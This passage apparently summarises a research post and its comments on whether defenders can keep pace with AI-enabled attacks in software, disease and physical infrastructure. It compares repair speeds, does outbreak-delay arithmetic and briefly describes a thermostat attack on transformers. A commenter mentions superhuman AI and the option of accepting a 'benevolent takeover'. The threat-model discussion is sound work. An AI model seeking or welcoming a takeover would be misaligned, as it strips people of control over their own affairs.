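| Speed of repair | Fast for browsers, but years or decades for some infrastructure | Usually slower than the disease spreads | Years to replace large power transformers |
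| How AI might help defenders | Proving software correct, patching automatically | Detecting outbreaks early, designing vaccines | Watching for threats, responding faster |
| Chance of recovery | Good if clean copies exist, but stolen secrets stay stolen | Survivors can recover, but a severe enough epidemic might leave too few | Good for buildings, poor if attackers keep control of the territory |

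A finished software patch costs almost nothing to copy, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that operators of critical infrastructure sometimes can't install one. The equipment may have to run without interruption, the company that wrote the software may have closed, or other machines may work only with the old version. Many hospitals have scanners and pumps with the same problems.

With a disease, each day of delay can do more harm than the day before. If infections double every five days and a countermeasure takes 100 days, each original case becomes about a million, unless the disease runs out of people to infect or people change their behaviour. If AI cuts the delay to 50 days, each original case becomes only about 1,000. Speeding up the response helps far more here than it would against an attacker who steals records at a steady rate. But a vaccine also has to pass safety tests, and factories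 have to make a dose for each person. AI may not speed up either step as much as it speeds up the design.

Physical defence varies more, since thick walls keep working but interceptors run out. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which the United States spent heavily during the Cold War but failed to build a shield against nuclear missiles.

Barten and Martin call their estimates speculative, and AI helped write about half of their text. Ben Pace objected in a comment to publishing research written that way. Another commenter, Seth Herd, thought the ideas were worthwhile but that such defences would work only against AI systems of roughly human ability. Against one that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level, he expects them to gain the defenders months or years. He thinks that in the long run the world would probably have to prevent the spread of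 such systems or accept a benevolent takeover. Barten replied that people disagree about how capable the strongest AI will be and how it might attack, and that they might agree about the balance between attack and defence if they first settled on a scenario.

These fields are also less separate than the table suggests, because computers control physical equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that makes digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers. The manufacturer could patch the thermostats within days, but a hospital that relied on those transformers might wait years for normal power.
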